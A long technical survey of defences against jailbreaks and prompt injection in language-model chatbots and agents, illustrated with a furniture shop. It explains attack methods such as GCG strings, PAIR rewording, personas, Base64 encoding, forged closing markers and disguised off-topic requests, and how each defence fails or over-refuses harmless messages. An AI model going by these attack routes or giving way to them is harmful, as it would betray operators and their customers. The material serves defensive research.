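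A message of 168 characters that ends in an attack string of 96 is close to the average in the Llama 2 tests. With q at 10%, the defence replaces 16 of the message's characters, about nine of them in the string. If k is 8, each copy has about an 80% chance of defeating the attack, and a vote over ten copies fails less than 1% of the time. If k is 20, the defence never changes enough characters, so the certificate gives no guarantee.

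The assumption is reasonable for GCG strings because they depend on exact tokens, and one wrong character can change several tokens. It fits ordinary prose poorly, because a persuasive paragraph stays persuasive even with a typo in every other word, and the model can usually read it. There may be no realistic k at which a PAIR prompt reliably fails.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the assumption fails even for strings. They measured how often GCG and PAIR attacks still worked on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna-7B after different numbers of changed characters. Success fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. For GCG on Llama 2, with scattered swaps, this curve fitted well:

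attack success rate after k changes ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

PAIR's success generally fell more slowly and levelled off higher.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore replace the strict assumption with a weaker one, in which the attack may still succeed with probability up to ε after k or more changes. The curve above drops below 5% at six changes, so a defender who accepts an ε of 5% would set k to 6. They suggest ten copies to reach a 95% guarantee, but their formula gives over 99% with two copies.

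That surprisingly good figure points to a problem with how they estimate ε. The proof depends on the chance that one particular attack survives a random alteration, but the curve averages over many attacks. An average of 5% could mean that each attack survives 5% of the time, so voting would stop nearly all of them. But the average would also be 5% if one attack in twenty survived every time, and voting would not reduce that share. The levelling-off suggests that some attacks do survive every time. The certificate also assumes that the attacker does not adapt to the altered copies.

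Erase-and-check is an input guard rather than a transformation, and it offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on the attack being fragile. In the version Ji and colleagues ran, it removes tokens one by one from the end of the message and uses the target model to check whether each shortened version is harmful. If any of 20 versions looks harmful, it rejects the message.

If an attacker adds a string of at most d tokens to a forbidden request, and the guard checks the versions left after removing one token, two tokens, and so on up to d, one of those versions will be exactly the original request. The guard therefore catches the attack whenever it would have caught the original request on its own, whatever the string contains. But this proof covers only text added in a known place and up to a known length. If the attacker rewrites the request itself as a story or a poem, removing tokens will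 not recover the original.

| | SmoothLLM's certificate | Erase-and-check's certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption about the attack | The string fails after k changed characters | The string has at most d tokens, in a known position |
| Assumption about the model | It refuses once the string fails | It recognises the plain request as harmful |
| Coverage of fluent rewording | None in practice | None |

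Checking so many versions of a harmless message gives the checker many chances to reject it by mistake. With Vicuna as the checker, erase-and-check rejected 18% to 20% of prompts from two harmless benchmarks, compared with 11% to 12% for a single check. With Llama 2, it rejected 25% to 27%. A more capable checker makes far fewer of these mistakes. With GPT-3.5, the rate was only 3% to 4% in the 2024 preprint.

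Erase-and-check also beat SemanticSmooth against adaptive PAIR, with attack success rates of 29% on Vicuna and 19% on GPT-3.5. The certificate doesn't explain this result, because PAIR does more than add a string to the prompt. The checker was probably detecting the harmful request itself, as any input guard might.

### Scrambling and then repairing

*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (Lin, Niu and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of alteration. The defence first damages each copy by changing random characters or words, then repairs it with one of SemanticSmooth's seven operations so the target model receives readable text. If the vote favours refusal, the user gets one of the refusals. Otherwise, the user gets an answer to the original message, so the alterations can't corrupt an order number. The drawback is that an attack that gets past the vote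 reaches the model unaltered.

Repairing the damaged copies did not restore GCG attacks. On Qwen2.5-7B, the attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time when the copies were only damaged, and 1.0% when they were also repaired. A paraphraser has little chance of reconstructing a GCG string's exact tokens from a garbled copy. A fluent argument is much easier to reconstruct, but the comparison did not include attacks of that kind.

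The paper does include PAIR attacks run against each defended system. Both SemanticSmooth and the new method use a learned policy in these results:

| Defence | Vicuna-7B | Llama 2 7B | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-3.5 | Instructions followed, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM | 60% | 8% | 28% | 40% | 31% |
| SemanticSmooth | 28% | 4% | 16% | 22% | 56% |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify | 22% | 2% | 12% | 16% | 58% |
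| Erase-and-check | 12% | 2% | 6% | 10% | 34% |

Without a defence, Qwen followed 62% of the instructions, so the new method lowers that rate only slightly. It consistently beats SemanticSmooth, but only by two to six points. Erase-and-check again stopped at least as many attacks as the new method, but it interfered much more with ordinary use.

These adaptive results may be too favourable to the defences. Against Disrupt-and-Rectify, PAIR's success rate was only 0 to 4 points higher than that of prompts written for the undefended models. Against SemanticSmooth on Vicuna, the same comparison showed a rise of 6 points, whereas Ji and colleagues found a rise of 14 on a larger Vicuna. Lin and colleagues' version of PAIR may not have adapted very well. A more recent attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded against Disrupt-and-Rectify on 38% of requests on Vicuna and Qwen and 31% on GPT-3.5, although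 its prompts weren't written against that defence.

The "guaranteed" in the title refers to a theorem about voting in general. To fail with probability at most ε, the defence needs each altered copy to produce a refusal with probability at least:

α ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) )

With ten copies and an ε of 5%, the bound requires α to be at least 89%. The exact binomial formula requires only about 70%, so the bound is quite loose at this N, although Lin and colleagues call it tight. More importantly, the theorem doesn't show that the defence reaches either figure. An operator can measure α for known attacks, but not for attacks nobody has written yet.

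To connect α to the amount of damage q, they assume that α(q) ≥ α(0) + Lq and call L a Lipschitz constant. But a Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function can change and doesn't ensure that the function rises. The inequality requires refusals to increase at least in proportion to the damage, so assuming it is close to assuming that the defence works. This assumption is again most doubtful for fluent attacks.

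### Counting the model calls

An undefended chatbot needs one model call to answer a simple message. With ten copies, the smoothing defences need many more:

| Method | Rewriting or repair | Answers | Judging or checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Single paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| SmoothLLM | 0 | 10 | 0–10 | 10–20 |
| Erase-and-check, 20 versions | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |
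| SemanticSmooth | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Disrupt-and-Rectify, message accepted | 10 | 11 | 0–10 | 21–31 |

The ranges depend on whether the judge is a list of refusal phrases, which takes almost no compute, or another language model. SemanticSmooth also runs its small policy network once per message.

Many of these calls can run in parallel, so the delay may increase less than the cost. On one graphics processor, Ji and colleagues measured average times of 0.7 seconds for undefended Vicuna, 7.8 for SmoothLLM and 51 for SemanticSmooth. With four processors, the times fell to 0.2, 0.6 and 3.4 seconds. Lin and colleagues report 7.7 seconds for Disrupt-and-Rectify with ten copies. That is surprisingly fast for a method that adds repair calls to SmoothLLM's procedure, and it is hard to reconcile with SemanticSmooth's 51 seconds.

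A shop using this defence has to run the extra copies for every message an honest customer sends, while an attacker generates a string once and can often reuse it. Robey and colleagues argue that the defence needs few queries compared with the attack, since GCG makes about 256,000 to produce one string. This is the wrong comparison for a shop because it leaves out how often each side has to repeat the work.

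When an agent has tools, each copy of the broken-lamp message may lead the model to propose a refund. The software has to hold all the proposals until the vote is over and then execute only one, or the shop could refund the same lamp ten times. If handling the message takes three model calls (to find the order, issue the refund and write the reply) and the shop votes at every step, SmoothLLM needs 30 answers instead of three.

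Smoothing takes far less computation with two copies than with ten. With two copies and swaps, SmoothLLM cut GCG's success rate from 98% to 14% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3% on Llama 2. Disrupt-and-Rectify with two copies held GCG's success rate to 1% or less on Llama 2 and took 1.6 seconds per message. However, both tests used optimised strings, and a single paraphrase already removes most of their advantage.

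## Adding reminders, markers and optimised text around the message

A wrapper takes much less compute than a vote over ten copies, because the software keeps the user's words, adds text around them and calls the target model once. But the whole attack still reaches the model, so a wrapper works only if the added text influences the model more than the attack does.

The table shows what seven wrappers do to one harmless message: "My lamp arrived broken. Can I have a refund?" The wrappers' wording is adapted to the furniture shop, except for the Defensive Prompt Patch, a sentence produced by an automated search.

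| Wrapper | What the target model receives | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Self-reminder | Answer this customer responsibly. My lamp arrived broken. Can I have a refund? Remember to write nothing harmful. | Apply the safety training it already has |
| In-context defence | A sample harmful request and a sample refusal, then: My lamp arrived broken. Can I have a refund? | Generalise from the refusal it has just read |
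| Spotlighting | Text with ^ between the words comes from a customer. My^lamp^arrived^broken.^Can^I^have^a^refund? | Read the altered text and keep track of its source |
| Sandwiching | Help with orders and refunds. My lamp arrived broken. Can I have a refund? Remember, you are helping with orders and refunds. | Return to the operator's task |
| Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) | My lamp arrived broken. Can I have a refund? (then 20 tokens that look like gibberish) | React to the tokens as the model used in the search did |
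| Defensive Prompt Patch | My lamp arrived broken. Can I have a refund? Kindly furnish a thorough response to the former user's question. | React to the sentence as it did during the search |
| Polymorphic Prompt Assembling | The customer's text is between "== 7KQ BEGIN ==" and "== 7KQ END ==". == 7KQ BEGIN == My lamp arrived broken. Can I have a refund? == 7KQ END == | Respect markers that change with every message |

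### Reminders and sample refusals

*Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders* (Xie, Yi and colleagues, 2023) tested the self-reminder on 580 prompts, made by combining each of 58 jailbreaks from a public website with each of ten harmful requests. On ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, the attack success rate fell from 67.21% to 19.34%. It fell from 20% to 5% on GPT-4 and from 14% to 5% on Llama 2 13B, but only from 87% to 70% on Vicuna-13B. Vicuna's developers had put little effort into safety training, so the model had little learned safety behaviour for the reminder to activate.

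These results are out of date because 57 of the 58 jailbreaks used a persona, and fixed personas rarely work on newer models. Researchers still use the method for comparison, including in *Beyond the Prompt* (2026).

The reminder was much less effective when the attacker's message included a made-up reply in which ChatGPT had already agreed to cooperate. When this method was used to extract email addresses from one common domain, the reminder reduced the attack's success rate only from 93% to 80%. The original reminder also covers only harmful or misleading content, so a shop that wants to protect a discount code would have to write its own.

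In-context defence gives the model examples of refusals rather than instructions to refuse. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) placed one or two harmful requests, each with a refusal, before the user's message. On requests from the AdvBench list, two examples cut the success rate of GCG strings computed on other models from 60% to 4% on Vicuna-7B and from 21% to 0% on Llama 2 7B. Against PAIR's fluent prompts, the rate fell from 20% to 2% on GPT-4 but only from 59% to 48% on Vicuna.

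Wei and colleagues explain the effect by treating the model as a mixture of a safe and a harmful way of answering, where the harmful one has a starting weight of λ. Each sample refusal is much more likely under the safe way, so it shifts the odds towards that way by a factor of at least e^Δ. The number of examples k needed to bring the expected harm within ε of the safe level is then at most about:

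k = (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε))

An attacker can use the same mechanism by filling a message with examples of harmful compliance. If every example shifts the odds equally, k_A harmful examples against k_D refusals give:

odds of the harmful way = λ/(1 − λ) · e^(Δ(k_A − k_D))

So the side with more examples should win. On Vicuna, two example refusals cut the success rate of an attack with one harmful example from 8% to 1%, but an attack with ten still succeeded 56% of the time, down from 87%. The theoretical model simplifies by assuming that earlier examples change only the mixture of ways of answering, not the answers each way produces.

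Defenders can only draw their examples from known attacks, and a test may overstate how well the defence works if its attacks resemble those examples. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), who got good results with sample refusals, warn about both problems in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*. Wei and colleagues took their sample requests from AdvBench, the list they also used for testing.

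### Marking the text

Hines and colleagues prefer to mark untrusted text, and describe three ways to do it. Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking puts a symbol between the words, as in the lamp example. Encoding converts the text into a format such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In each case, the system prompt explains the marking and tells the model not to obey anything inside the marked text.

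Hines and colleagues tested this on 1,000 synthetic documents, each with an injected instruction to reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 summarised the documents, a warning without markers had almost no effect. Delimiters cut the attack success rate by about half, datamarking cut it from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding cut it to zero. But GPT-3.5 also became much worse at ordinary tasks when the text was encoded, so they recommend encoding only for stronger models, which at the time meant GPT-4. The keyword attacks were very simple, so the results are weak evidence of how well these defences would work against an attacker who tries harder.

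It is also unclear why marking works. Hines and colleagues suspect that it helps the model keep track of where text came from, but they acknowledge that they don't really know. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, in tests that inserted a marker every eight characters in emails, the benefit came mainly from breaking up the tokens of the attack's trigger phrases. If that is right, datamarking would be similar to retokenisation and carry the same risk of weakening refusals.

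Sandwiching repeats the trusted task after the untrusted text. In *Sandwich Defense*, Schulhoff gives the example of a translation tool whose prompt asks for a French translation, presents the user's text and then reminds the model that it is translating. According to *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023), the reminder is meant to switch the model back to its task if an injected instruction has drawn it away.

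*AgentDojo* (2024), a test suite for agents with tools, includes a defence in which the software repeats the user's request after every tool call. The paper describes this as reasonable against its own fixed attack but likely to fail against attackers who adapt. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports that injections succeeded 29.9% of the time with this defence on the same test suite.

### Markers that change with every message

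An attacker who knows a fixed marker can type the closing marker and continue as if the rest of the message came from the operator. Wang, Nagaraja and colleagues (2025), in *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack*, therefore have the software draw a pair of markers at random from a list for each message. They call this Polymorphic Prompt Assembling. If the list has n pairs, the attacker knows the whole list, and an attack with a wrong guess still succeeds with average probability p, the chance of success is:

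P = 1/n + ((n − 1)/n) · p

With 100 pairs and a p of 5%, the formula gives 5.95%, but it covers only one attempt with one guess. Over 100 attempts, an attacker has a 63% chance of guessing the right pair at least once, and one message can contain several guesses.

Wang and colleagues tried to lower p by having a language model produce variations of the best markers and keeping those that resisted attacks. Long markers made of ordinary keyboard characters, with explicit labels such as BEGIN, worked best, and emoji worked worst. The instruction that explains the markers mattered even more. In one test on GPT-3.5, attacks succeeded 21% of the time with the best of five instructions and 95% of the time with the worst.

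In the main test, 1,200 attack prompts succeeded 1.8% of the time on GPT-3.5, 1.9% on GPT-4, 4.3% on DeepSeek-V3 and 8.2% on Llama 3.3 70B. There are no undefended rates for comparison, and the agent's only task was to summarise text.

A fresh random marker is safer than one from a list. Hines and colleagues had already suggested this, since a marker of k characters from a set of N has N^k possible values, or about 24 million for five characters from a set of 30. Dorzhiev and Liu (2026), in *Strengthening Polymorphic Prompt Assembling*, generate a new pair of markers for every message. On Llama 3.3 70B, this cut the success rate of one attack, which combined disguised spelling with a sense of urgency, from 88% to 38%. Disguised attacks had succeeded on that model only 0.6% of the time in Wang and colleagues' test, so their results depended heavily on which attacks they used. Salesforce's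 *Use Random Sequence Enclosures and Prompt Sandwiching* now recommends that developers use both fresh random markers and sandwiching.

### Why markers fit jailbreaks badly

An attack that succeeds 38% of the time against markers nobody can guess doesn't need to escape from them. Neither does a jailbreak.

Hines and colleagues note that a request to transfer fifty dollars can be harmless when the user makes it and an attack when it appears in a document. A marker helps in that case by identifying who wrote the text, but it doesn't show whether a customer's own request is allowed, which is what matters in a jailbreak.

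Some of these wrappers could help a jailbreaker. An agent that repeats the user's request after each tool call, as in AgentDojo, will repeat a jailbreaker's forbidden request too. The shop should have the agent repeat the shop's own task instead. Encoding is riskier still. Attackers use Base64 to get requests past safety training, so an operator who encodes every customer's message may be disguising the harmful ones.

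Markers can still limit a customer's authority. The shop could tell the model that marked text comes from a customer, who may ask about orders but can't change the rules. This should help when a customer pastes in a fake manager's note that authorises a discount. It would do little to stop a customer who openly asks for a play in which an assistant reads out the staff code.

### Searching for a protective string

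*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) uses the attackers' search method for defence. GCG searches for a string that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing, while RPO searches for one that makes a refusal likely, even after the attacker has chosen the best available attack.

Write x for a harmful request, A for the set of training attacks, a(x) for the request after attack a, and s for the protective string. The loss is high when a refusal is unlikely:

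L(a(x), s) = −log P(refusal | a(x) followed by s)

RPO then tries to solve a minimax problem, summed over the training requests:

s* = the s that minimises Σ max L(a(x), s), where the maximum is over every a in A

In the paper's own version, the attacker picks the attack that makes a harmful answer most likely, instead of the one that makes a refusal least likely. The two will usually coincide. The search works as follows:

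1. Add the current string to 25 harmful requests.
2. Every 50 steps, attack these requests with GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks, and keep the most effective attack for each. GCG and PAIR write new prompts against the current string.
3. Use the gradients of Llama 2 7B to find token swaps that should make refusals more likely, test a sample of them and keep the best.
4. Stop after 500 steps.

On the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, the finished string cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on GPT-4 and from 82% to 16% on Vicuna-13B. GCG's success rate fell to zero on all six models tested. When PAIR ran against the defended Vicuna model, its success rate was only slightly higher, at 20%.

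But the maximum covers only the attacks in A. An attack outside the set can have a much higher loss, and nothing in the search reduces it unless it happens to resemble a training attack. Zhou and colleagues also tried the string on HarmBench, which has 400 requests of more varied kinds:

| Attack | In the training set? | GPT-3.5, no defence | GPT-3.5, RPO | GPT-4, no defence | GPT-4, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
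| GCG | Yes | 42.6% | 9.3% | 22.3% | 9.0% |
| PAIR | Yes | 36.3% | 29.4% | 33.8% | 31.2% |
| TAP | No | 38.9% | 33.0% | 37.6% | 35.8% |
| Harmful examples | No | 27.6% | 25.9% | 9.3% | 7.0% |
| Persuasion | No | 11.3% | 10.0% | 11.6% | 10.9% |
| AutoDAN | No | 6.5% | 3.2% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

Only GCG's success rate fell by a large amount. PAIR was also in the training set, but it generates new prose for every request, and HarmBench includes kinds of request, such as copyright infringement, that were missing from training. Whether an attack was included in training matters less than whether its prompts and goals resemble the training examples.

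The theorem Zhou and colleagues give for unseen attacks doesn't fill this gap. As printed, it compares the defended model under the training attacks with the undefended model under the new attack. A stronger new attack therefore makes the guaranteed improvement larger, which is the opposite of what they conclude in the text.

The string slightly lowered the quality of ordinary answers, from 9.32 to 9.20 out of 10 on GPT-4 and from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna. The model sometimes mentioned the string in its reply, mostly when the user's message was short. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding it only to longer messages, but that would give attackers a reason to write short ones.

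Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Defensive Prompt Patch*, search for a readable sentence d and include harmless requests in the score:

score = α · log P(refusal | attack followed by d) + β · log P(good answer | harmless request followed by d)

The weights α and β set the balance between safety and usefulness. A language model writes variations of a starting sentence. The search keeps the ones with the best scores, replaces words with synonyms, swaps sentences between candidates and has the language model revise the results.

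The average success rate of six attacks prepared against undefended models fell from 51.5% to 3.8% on Llama 2 7B and from 98.5% to 2.0% on Mistral-7B. Attacks prepared against the defended models succeeded more often, averaging 15.9% and 46.9% respectively, though the mix of attacks was slightly different. On harmless requests, Llama 2's answers were about as good as before, while Mistral's answers beat a reference model's 75% of the time, down from 90%.

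Wording chosen by a search can cause problems for ordinary customers. Mistral's patch reads, "Begin the reply with 'I'm sorry' if the client's query relates to defective components." The search presumably arrived at "defective components" as a strange synonym for harmful content, but the phrase also covers a customer asking about a broken lamp. The apology itself would be harmless, but refusals begin the same way, so the model might go on to refuse the refund.

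### Before the message, after it, or both

The patch for Llama 2 is an instruction to respond thoroughly and doesn't mention safety, so its position may matter more than its meaning. Xiong and colleagues tested patches before and after the message, using three starting sentences for each position. GCG strings prepared in advance succeeded 13% of the time with the patch before the message and 6% with it after. When GCG ran against the defended model, those rates rose to 57% and 15%. A GCG string normally sits at the end of the prompt, right before the answer, so a patch after the message separates the string from the answer.

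Xie and colleagues found the opposite order on ChatGPT. Reminders on both sides of the message worked best, and a reminder only before it worked better than one only after it. They suggest this is because training prompts often start by giving the model a role, so text at the start influences its behaviour more. Most of their attacks told the model to adopt a persona, which competes with that role.

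The effect of position also depends on the model. In AgentDojo, injections near the end of a tool's output worked best on GPT-4o, with success rates of up to 70%. In Laddha and colleagues' tests, opposite positions worked best for the Qwen and gpt-oss models. An operator who can't test every arrangement should probably put the reminder on both sides of the message, which adds only a few dozen tokens. In a long conversation, the software should also repeat it around each new message, because a reminder only at the start gets further from the model's answer with every turn.

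## Putting the model inside a program with fixed steps and typed inputs

An operator can also write an ordinary program that calls the model at fixed points, gives it one small job each time, and decides in code what happens next. DSPy, a popular open-source framework for building such programs, has three main parts:

- A signature declares what goes into a step and what comes out. For the furniture shop, the inputs might be a customer's message and the refund rules, and the output a reply.
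- A module calls the model to carry out a signature. One standard module asks the model to reason step by step before it gives the output.
- An optimiser runs the program on training examples, scores the results against a metric the developer has chosen, and keeps the instructions and worked examples that score best.

DSPy still turns each signature into a text prompt that includes the field names and an answer format. If an input field holds free text, the customer's whole message goes into that prompt, including any attack.

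### Three reasons a program might help

A program like this can resist jailbreaks better than a plain chatbot for three separate reasons, and a single success rate doesn't show which one is responsible.

The program's prompt may have clearer instructions or more useful examples. It then works like a reminder or a set of sample refusals, and the model still receives the whole attack. The program may also add checking steps, so an attack has to get past several model calls. Finally, it may limit what the target model receives from the user by having an early step read the message and pass on only a few fixed values, such as an order number and a type of request.

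The consistency argument depends on limiting how many different inputs the target model can receive, and only the narrower channel does that. The published defences built with DSPy rely on better prompts and extra checks instead.

### DSPy Guardrails

Yu and He, in *DSPy Guardrails*, defended gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an old OpenAI model, against CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code. Their DSPy program takes the user's text and a description of the safeguard, and returns an answer. They tried 20 attack prompts on three versions:

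| Version | Attacks that worked | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt with eight examples | 15 of 20 | 75% |
| DSPy program, not optimised | 6 of 20 | 30% |
| DSPy program, optimised | 1 of 20 | 5% |

The prompt that gave the 75% rate already contained the eight examples that the optimised program used, so 75% is not the rate for an undefended model. The drop to 30% probably comes from the layout of the signature, the safeguard description and the reasoning step. The further drop to 5% comes from the optimiser. Both drops result from a better prompt, since the program has no checking step and passes on the user's text unchanged.

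The 5% is one success in 20 prompts, which is compatible with a true rate as high as 25%. Yu and He also didn't test harmless messages, other attacks or attackers who revised their prompts against the defence. An operator can't conclude much from this about a current model.

### AegisLLM

Cai, Shabihi and colleagues (2025), in *AegisLLM*, add checking steps. Their system handles a message as follows:

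1. An orchestrator decides whether the message concerns a forbidden topic. If it does, a deflector returns a fixed refusal.
2. Otherwise, a responder answers the original message.
3. An evaluator checks the answer. If it finds a problem, the message goes back to the orchestrator with that finding, and the deflector can then refuse.

The orchestrator and the evaluator are in effect guards made from prompted language models. The responder still reads everything the user wrote.

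With Llama 3 8B in these roles, the average harm score on the StrongREJECT benchmark, which runs from 0 to 1, fell from 0.078 to 0.038. The undefended score was already low, so there was little room to improve. False refusals barely changed. The system fully refused 7.9% of the prompts in PHTest, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, compared with 7.1% for the model alone. In the same evaluation, self-reminders lowered the harm score further, to 0.015, but made the model fully refuse 55.7% of the harmless prompts.

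DSPy optimised the prompts of the orchestrator and the evaluator on 50 samples from each of these two benchmarks, which may have inflated the results. In another experiment, Cai and colleagues took the 15 attacks that worked best on the undefended model and optimised the system on examples of five of them, then of all 15. After seeing five, it refused 60.7% of prompts from all 15 attacks. After seeing all 15, it still refused only 73.0%, and false refusals rose from 8.7% to 10.3%. The attacks in this experiment did not adapt to the defence.

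A test on a different task, in which the orchestrator had to flag multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, isolates the effect of optimisation. With Llama 3 8B, optimisation raised the share it flagged from 74.0% to 97.9%, and with GPT-4o from 68.1% to 89.6%. The share of ordinary exam questions it flagged by mistake also rose, from 5.4% to 8.3% with Llama and from 3.7% to 4.9% with GPT-4o. A better prompt can make a checking step more sensitive, but these questions were not disguised, so the gain against jailbreaks may be smaller.

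### AlcaTRAz

An optimiser can also search for a fixed way to alter the message. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, 2026) uses genetic programming, which creates small rule trees by combining and mutating those that score best. Each rule picks a relative position in the message and inserts punctuation marks before, after or around the token there. The search ran for 105 generations of 50 trees, using 230 training prompts. The winning tree then alters every message in the same way, without extra model calls.

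This doesn't narrow the input, because all the user's words remain. It is closer to SmoothLLM, but with one copy of the prompt and a learned pattern instead of random changes.

The test covered 33 open models and 22 kinds of attack. A judge scored each answer from 0 for a refusal to 10 for full compliance:

| | No defence | AlcaTRAz |
|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts, average score | 6.65 | 4.48 |
| Attack prompts with a score of 8–10 | 49.8% | 26.9% |
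| Attack prompts with a score of 0–2 | 6.1% | 50.1% |
| Ordinary questions, average score (higher is better) | 8.62 | 8.35 |

The defence roughly halved the most harmful answers but slightly worsened performance on short factual questions. The results are broad, but they don't show whether the learning matters, because Reš and colleagues didn't compare their tree with the same number of punctuation marks placed at random. They call this the decisive missing experiment.

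AlcaTRAz also had the best combined score for safety and usefulness in 73.4% of model-attack pairs. But Llama Guard, one of the three defenses it was compared with, scored only 1.10 on ordinary questions, which means it blocked nearly all of them. Llama Guard was probably set up badly, so outscoring it is little evidence that AlcaTRAz works well.

Reš and colleagues do not claim that the defence is robust against an attacker who knows the rule. Such an attack would be easy, because the rule is deterministic and anyone who learns it can run it themselves while optimising a prompt. The defence was already weak against random search, an attack that optimises its prompts. The median score on those prompts was still 8.

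### Whether optimising for accuracy weakens security

Most developers who use DSPy optimise for accuracy on ordinary tasks, and the examples that help with those tasks might make the agent easier to attack. In *Does DSPy prompt optimization weaken adversarial robustness?*, Imran Ahamed (2026) tested this in June 2026 using GPT-4o-mini on five office tasks from AgentDojo. The attacks were prompt injections in the agent's data, not jailbreaks by the user.

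Against the harder of two attacks, the unoptimised agent resisted 80% of the time. The optimised agents resisted 60% or 73%, depending on the optimiser, averaged over three runs. The test had five tasks, so the gap between 80% and 60% is one task. Ahamed calls the trend suggestive and withdrew an earlier ranking of the optimisers after the extra runs contradicted it.

A deeper problem with the comparison is that the unoptimised agent completed none of its tasks. An agent that can't find the right email is also bad at following an instruction hidden in it, so the optimised agents may be less secure because they can do anything at all. On the easier attack, though, one optimiser raised task completion from 0% to 60% and the agent still resisted every attempt. A fairer test would start from a handwritten prompt that works.

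Larger studies address somewhat different questions. *SAPO* describes an optimiser that scores each candidate prompt for security as well as accuracy, and favours candidates above a minimum security level. It reached perfect security scores across six tasks when tested with attacks from the HarmBench benchmark. This suggests that developers can include security in the metric, but it doesn't show how much security is lost when an optimiser scores only accuracy. *When Prompt Optimization Becomes Jailbreaking* (2026) reports that optimisers of the same kind, when aimed at harmful output, make models' answers more dangerous across several model families, so attackers can use these tools as readily as developers can.

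Optimising for accuracy could plausibly weaken security, but this hasn't been proven yet. A shop that optimises its agent should rerun its attack tests afterwards.

### Telling an agent to keep to its purpose

Most developers limit an agent's scope by describing it in the system prompt. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works. They wrote system prompts for 21 agents with narrow jobs, such as booking medical appointments, and listed what each should answer and refuse. They then sent the agents 3,351 off-topic exam questions, first directly and then disguised as part of the agent's job. For example, a question about fractions became part of a compliance audit.

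Answering a question about fractions is harmless, but it shows that the user can take the agent outside its purpose. Qwen3 235B refused 99.3% of the direct questions but only 28.7% of the disguised ones. Llama 3.3 70B's refusal rate fell from 69.7% to 4.2%. The best commercial models did much better on the disguised questions, with Gemini 2.5 Pro refusing 99.2% and Claude Opus 4.1 refusing 95.2%.

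Lei and colleagues also tried adding one of two instructions after the user's message. One tells the model to restate the question in its shortest form and then respond. The other tells it to forget the text above and focus on the system prompt. The table shows the effect on disguised questions and on legitimate ones:

| Model | Disguised questions refused: no addition | Restate the question | Return to the system prompt | Legitimate questions accepted: no addition | Restate the question | Return to the system prompt |
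|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4% | 37% | 85% | 100% | 91% | 98% |
| Qwen3 30B | 24% | 73% | 97% | 85% | 89% | 86% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 18% | 19% | 69% | 74% | 93% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 63% | 75% | 73% | 99% | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 37% | 71% | 94% | 97% | 82% | 57% |

Some of these gains are very large for one added sentence. But the same sentence made Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refuse more than 40% of legitimate questions, so operators need to test it on the model they use. Lei and colleagues call the disguised questions "adaptive", meaning that they fit each agent's job, but nobody rewrote them to get around the added instructions.

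One successful attack also made the next one easier. In an agent for staff questions, Llama 3.3 70B refused 69% of disguised questions in a fresh conversation, but 3% after it had answered one such question. A program that doesn't pass the user's earlier words to the model would avoid this.

### Replacing the message with a form

The strongest version of the idea never shows the target model the user's words. Suppose the furniture shop has an agent that only books assembly visits. A model without tools reads each message and fills in a form, and ordinary code checks the form:

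| Field | Permitted values | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Book, move, cancel, list free times, give opening hours, other | Is it one of these six? |
| Order | Eight digits | Does the order belong to the logged-in customer? |
| Time | One of 40 slots | Is the slot free? |

The program then discards the message, carries out the request and replies from a template. For "Other", it replies with a polite sentence and a link to the staff.

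A customer with three orders can produce at most 246 valid forms (120 bookings, 120 moves, three cancellations and one for each remaining intent), so the shop can test them all with a script. An attacker may use a persona, a cipher or a poem to take complete control of the model that fills in the form, but that model can still produce only a form, and no combination of fields can be used to request a weapon or a haiku insulting the shop.

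This depends on enforcing the format. A prompt that only asks for one of six intents doesn't stop the model from returning something else. Many providers offer structured outputs, which restrict the model to a declared format, but the shop's code should still check the values again.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes several designs of this kind, including one for a furniture retailer's chatbot. In the action-selector pattern, the model only chooses from a list of predefined actions. In the context-minimisation pattern, a model may write the reply, but only after the program has removed the user's message. The paper gives the example of a customer who asks for a quote on a car and tries to talk the agent into a large discount. The program turns the message into a database query for current offers and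 then removes the message from the context, so the model that presents the offers never receives the request for a discount.

They reason through these designs without measuring them. The nearest measurements are in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025), which tests a similar channel against prompt injection in documents. One model reads the untrusted text and may pass on only whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. Another model, which can act, sees only those values. The design also caps the length of lists, because a long enough list of numbers could spell out a sentence.

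| Agent | Injections that worked, before | Injections that worked, after | Tasks completed, before | Tasks completed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping (GPT-4o) | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings (GPT-4o) | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
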